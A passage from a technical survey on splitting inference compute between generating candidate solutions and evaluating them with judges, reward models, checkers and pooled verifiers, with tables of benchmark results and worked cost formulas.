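One study compared majority voting with choosing the solution that had the highest average judgment score. Judging looked better when both methods had the same number of solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when the comparison included the compute used for judging, majority voting did better.

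| Model and questions | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting with more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% with 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Score nearly doubled with 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% with 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% with 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% with 16 times |

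Some of these gains are small, since the AIME has 30 problems a year and 2.5% is less than one problem. Judgments helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. Training the evaluator also helped. A version that was only prompted needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, because more samples rarely change which answer is most common. Beyond that point, judgments are a better use of extra compute. They also suit proofs and programs, where correct solutions rarely match word for word, so a simple vote helps little.

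Singhi and colleagues estimated the best way to split compute when the budget is large enough to include judgments. The number of solutions should grow as compute to the power 0.57, and the number of judgments per solution as compute to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, a search should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each about 2.5 times as often.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

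A rule fitted to one model and evaluator may not suit another. Iyengar's planner instead starts with a pilot sample of solutions, each labelled right or wrong and judged by the evaluator. From this sample, it estimates how hard the problems are and how often the evaluator errs. It then predicts the success rate of each way to divide the budget and picks the one with the highest prediction.

In one test, eight prompted judges evaluated solutions, and each judgment took as much compute as generating a solution. The table shows by how many percentage points, on average, each rule fell short of the best choice in hindsight.

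| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Planner using the pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Adapted version of Singhi and colleagues' rule | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one judgment per solution | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judgments per solution | 1.69 | 3.84 |

One judgment was nearly ideal on MATH-500, where the judges shared many mistakes, but one was too few on GPQA. The adapted rule did well on one of these sets and worse on the other. Iyengar notes that this comparison tests whether the rule transfers to new settings and doesn't contradict the original result.

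Always using the strongest generator can fail too. In a simulation on MATH, generating a solution with Llama-3-70B took about eight times as much compute as with Llama-3-8B. A budget of 4 units was too small for even one solution under the strongest-model rule, while the planner generated three with the smaller model and solved 36% of the problems.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because an error that affects every option equally leaves their order unchanged. On programming-contest problems, its largest forecast errors averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but its choices lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

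These comparisons leave out the resources used by the pilot. For the programming problems, the pilot used 6,720 labelled programs, with 32 solutions from each of three generators for each of 70 problems. That is easy to justify for a system that will run for months, but not for a single batch of 50 problems.

When a system picks at random among accepted programs, finding another after the first doesn't improve its chance of success. Stopping at the first one requires no planning, and in Iyengar's simulations it used 5–25% less of the budget with about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems and updating the plan along the way raised success by 0.56 points.

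### Filtering software patches

Filtering can reject correct solutions, a loss that a compute budget doesn't show. The judge cut the software agent's single-attempt success on SWE-Bench Verified from 32.5% to 25.1%, so it accepted about 77% of correct patches (25.1 / 32.5). The other 23% were lost because there was no second attempt to replace them.

With two attempts, a rejected patch may have an acceptable alternative. If all issues were equally hard, the success rate with the filter would be

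success with two attempts = a × (2 − s)

Choosing one of the two patches at random would still succeed 32.5% of the time. The filter beats that if it accepts fewer than about 70% of all patches. If it accepted 25% of wrong patches, s would be 42%, and its success rate would be 25% with one attempt, 40% with two and 53% with four. Real issues vary in difficulty, which would make the gains smaller.

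The program doesn't need an acceptance threshold if it must submit something. In Iyengar's test, submitting the highest-scoring patch matched the best threshold with one attempt and beat every threshold with two or more.

Filtering can still be worthwhile for a single attempt if wrong patches do harm. If a correct patch is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting every patch is worth 0.325 − 0.675 = −0.35 per issue. Filtering with the same assumed 25% false accept rate is worth 0.251 − 0.169 = 0.08.

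### Is there a right share for evaluation?

Wei and colleagues recommend giving evaluation roughly 20–30% of inference compute and say that this "yields robust gains" across studies. They cite no studies and give no data to support this range.

The range doesn't fit written judgments well. In Singhi and colleagues' formula, evaluation takes λV / (1 + λV) of the compute, where λ is the length of a judgment relative to the solution and V is the number of judgments per solution. One judgment as long as the solution takes 50%, and one twice as long takes 67%. With 32 of the longer judgments, the share is 98%. To keep the share at 25%, a search could give only one in six solutions a single longer judgment.

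A reward model between a quarter and two-fifths of the generator's size would take a share within the range if it read each solution once. Spending 20% on a fast checker would mean running needless tests. In the invented budget, the trained model came closest to the range, at 17% of the combined cost of generation and evaluation, but written judgments cost less per solved problem even though their share was 67%.

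The recommendation is therefore at most a starting point for trained models. A small trial that moves part of the budget from one use to the other gives better evidence about a particular search.

### A cheap checker before a trained model

Two evaluators can cost less than one if the cheaper one runs first. Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, combined a deterministic checker with a process reward model for mathematics and science problems:

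1. The generator proposes four next steps for each partial solution, written as operations on named quantities with units.
2. The checker repeats each calculation and confirms that the units are consistent. It drops any step that fails.
3. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scores the remaining steps by whether they use the right principle and quantities for the problem.
4. Beam search keeps the partial solutions with the best total scores.

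The reward model is needed because a step can be calculated correctly and still be wrong. If a physics problem requires the initial velocity and the generator uses the final velocity, the step will still pass the unit and arithmetic checks.

If the checker rejects a share ρ of k proposed steps, the cost of scoring them with the reward model falls from

k × C to (1 − ρ) × k × C

where C is the cost of scoring one step. Here C was about 14.5 billion operations, and a check took about 0.05 billion. If the checker rejects 28% of four steps, the total falls from 58 billion operations to about 42 billion, including the checks.

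In the experiment, adding the checker made the reward model run 28% less often and cut search time by 22%, while accuracy on MATH rose from 81.0% to 82.6%. Widening the beam from 8 to 11 then brought scoring back to almost its original amount and raised accuracy to 83.8%. The checker may not account for all of the accuracy gain, because the reward model was also trained differently from standard models. The operation counts also exclude the generator, which still has to write every rejected step.

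The savings depend on the generator making mistakes that the checker can catch. A stronger generator that rarely makes arithmetic errors would leave the reward model with nearly as much work as before.

Running a low-compute evaluator first helps even more when the second takes far more compute. In the invented budget, the trained model accepts 18% of solutions. If only those go to the environment run, evaluation takes 0.2 + 0.18 × 9 = 1.82 units per solution instead of 9. If the two evaluators make independent mistakes, each solved problem takes 134 units, compared with 213 and 215 when either is used alone. Even if the trained model also accepts every wrong solution that passes the environment run, the total is only 144 units, because most of the saving comes from running the environment less often.

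One model can also do both quick and thorough checks. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues trained an evaluator that divides its compute between fast and slow modes, with extra training to make the fast mode more reliable.

### Adding and multiplying scores

When evaluators measure different things, a program can combine their scores instead of running them in stages. Wei and colleagues describe AlphaLLM, a search system that scores a node with a weighted sum:

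score = β1 × value + β2 × process reward + β3 × outcome reward

The weights set how much future success, the quality of the latest step and the final result each influence the search. They work as intended only if the scores are on similar scales. If one score runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, equal weights give the second far more influence.

When scores are added, a high one can also offset a low one. Suppose one step has a 0.99 chance of being correct but only a 0.35 chance of leading to the answer, perhaps because it just restates the problem, while another step scores 0.65 on both. Averaging ranks the first step higher, 0.67 to 0.65, but multiplying ranks the second higher, 0.42 to 0.35.

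*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* uses multiplication for this reason. Its method samples a next step and accepts it with probability

(step correctness × predicted future success)^α

A larger α makes the search stricter. If a step has scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the program accepts it 72% of the time with α at 1 and 19% with α at 5. After five rejections, it chooses among the rejected steps, favouring those with higher scores. Because a high score makes acceptance more likely but not certain, separate attempts can take different paths, and a vote among them picks the final answer. Beam search, by contrast, may fill every place in the beam with variants of one overrated step.

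The two scores come from versions of the same reward model. One version predicts whether a step is correct, and the other was trained on rollouts to predict the final result. Closely related networks can therefore provide different information if their training labels measure different things.

### Pooling many weak evaluators

When several evaluators predict whether an answer is right, the problem is how much weight to give each one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and prompted judges. The evaluators' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a simple average gave the poor ones too much influence.

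Weaver turns each score into a yes-or-no verdict and combines the verdicts with Bayes' rule. It starts from the odds that a typical solution is correct. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), where t is the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct solutions and f is the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones.

Estimating t and f normally requires many labelled solutions, but Weaver infers them mainly from how often the evaluators agree. Suppose 20% of solutions are correct, and two evaluators each accept 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. Each evaluator then accepts 26% of all solutions. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept the same solution 6.8% of the time. Because both verdicts depend on whether the solution is correct, this happens 17% of the time. Weaver looks for values of t and f that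 would produce the observed agreement between every pair of evaluators. It also uses labels for about 1% of the test set to estimate how many solutions are correct and to set thresholds.

The method assumes that evaluators make independent mistakes. Two copies of one evaluator would agree every time, and Weaver could wrongly count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

With 100 solutions per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report these results:

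| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 81.0% |

Iyengar tested the combined score on data released with Weaver. It also gave good results on MATH-500, but on GPQA it reached only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

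Part of the difference may come from the questions, since Iyengar used 646 GPQA questions and Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the Diamond subset. Weaver's settings also matter much more on GPQA than on MATH-500. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell to 52.0% when Saad-Falcon and colleagues fixed the threshold for reward models at 0.5, and also when they kept every evaluator instead of dropping those that accepted or rejected almost everything. On MATH-500, both versions still scored at least 88%. A pool that works well on one subject therefore needs to be tested again on another, with a single judge as the baseline.

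Running 33 evaluators takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They report that this cut evaluation compute by 99.97%, but their figures of 35.35 and 1.01 quintillion operations per question imply a cut of about 97%.

### When a second evaluator adds information

A second evaluator is useful if it catches wrong solutions that fooled the first. Its overall error rate doesn't show this. What matters is how it treats the solutions that the first one accepted:

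new odds = old odds × (share of accepted right solutions it also accepts) / (share of accepted wrong solutions it also accepts)

In the earlier example with one correct solution in five, an evaluator that accepted 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones gave an accepted solution a 69% chance of being correct. Adding a second evaluator with the same rates and independent errors would raise this to 95%. If the second instead accepted 80% of the wrong solutions that got past the first, the chance would rise only to 72%, and an exact copy of the first would leave it at 69%.

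Evaluators are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. Running a program can reveal an error that two models missed when reading it. Another prompted judge gets the same text and may accept the same wrong argument, which helps explain why extra judge calls added almost nothing on MATH-500.

Training can also teach an evaluator to detect errors that another misses. Zi and colleagues replaced the formula or a quantity in correct steps, then recalculated the result so that the altered steps still passed the checker. The reward model learned to distinguish the altered steps from the originals. Training on both kinds of change gave an average error-finding score of 75.4, compared with about 71 for either kind alone.

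A small audit can measure the overlap before the second evaluator is used throughout a search. This involves labeling a set of solutions that the first evaluator accepted and running the second on the same set. If the second accepts nearly equal shares of the right and wrong solutions, the compute is better used elsewhere. The audit should also count the right solutions that the second evaluator rejects, because requiring every evaluator to agree rejects more correct solutions, as it did with the unanimous panels for olympiad proofs.

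### The four forms compared

| Form | What it can score | Main error | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judgment | Any partial or finished solution | Accepting the model's own plausible mistakes | Almost nothing for token probabilities, but often more than the solution itself for long written judgments | Ordering steps when there is no checker or training data |
| Reward or value model | Partial or finished solutions similar to its training examples | Overrating flawed solutions, especially after a change of generator or subject | Labels and training, then usually one pass per node | Re-ranking answers, or guiding many searches on similar problems |
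| Deterministic checker | Finished solutions, and partial ones where an exact rule applies | Accepting a wrong solution because the tests or specification leave something out | Writing the specification, then usually little per check | Removing invalid steps and accepting final solutions |
| Environment feedback | The results of actions already carried out | Misreading a result, or trusting a noisy or faulty measurement | Running time, restoring earlier states and possible side effects | Actions with results that are hard to predict, or a last test of the best candidates |
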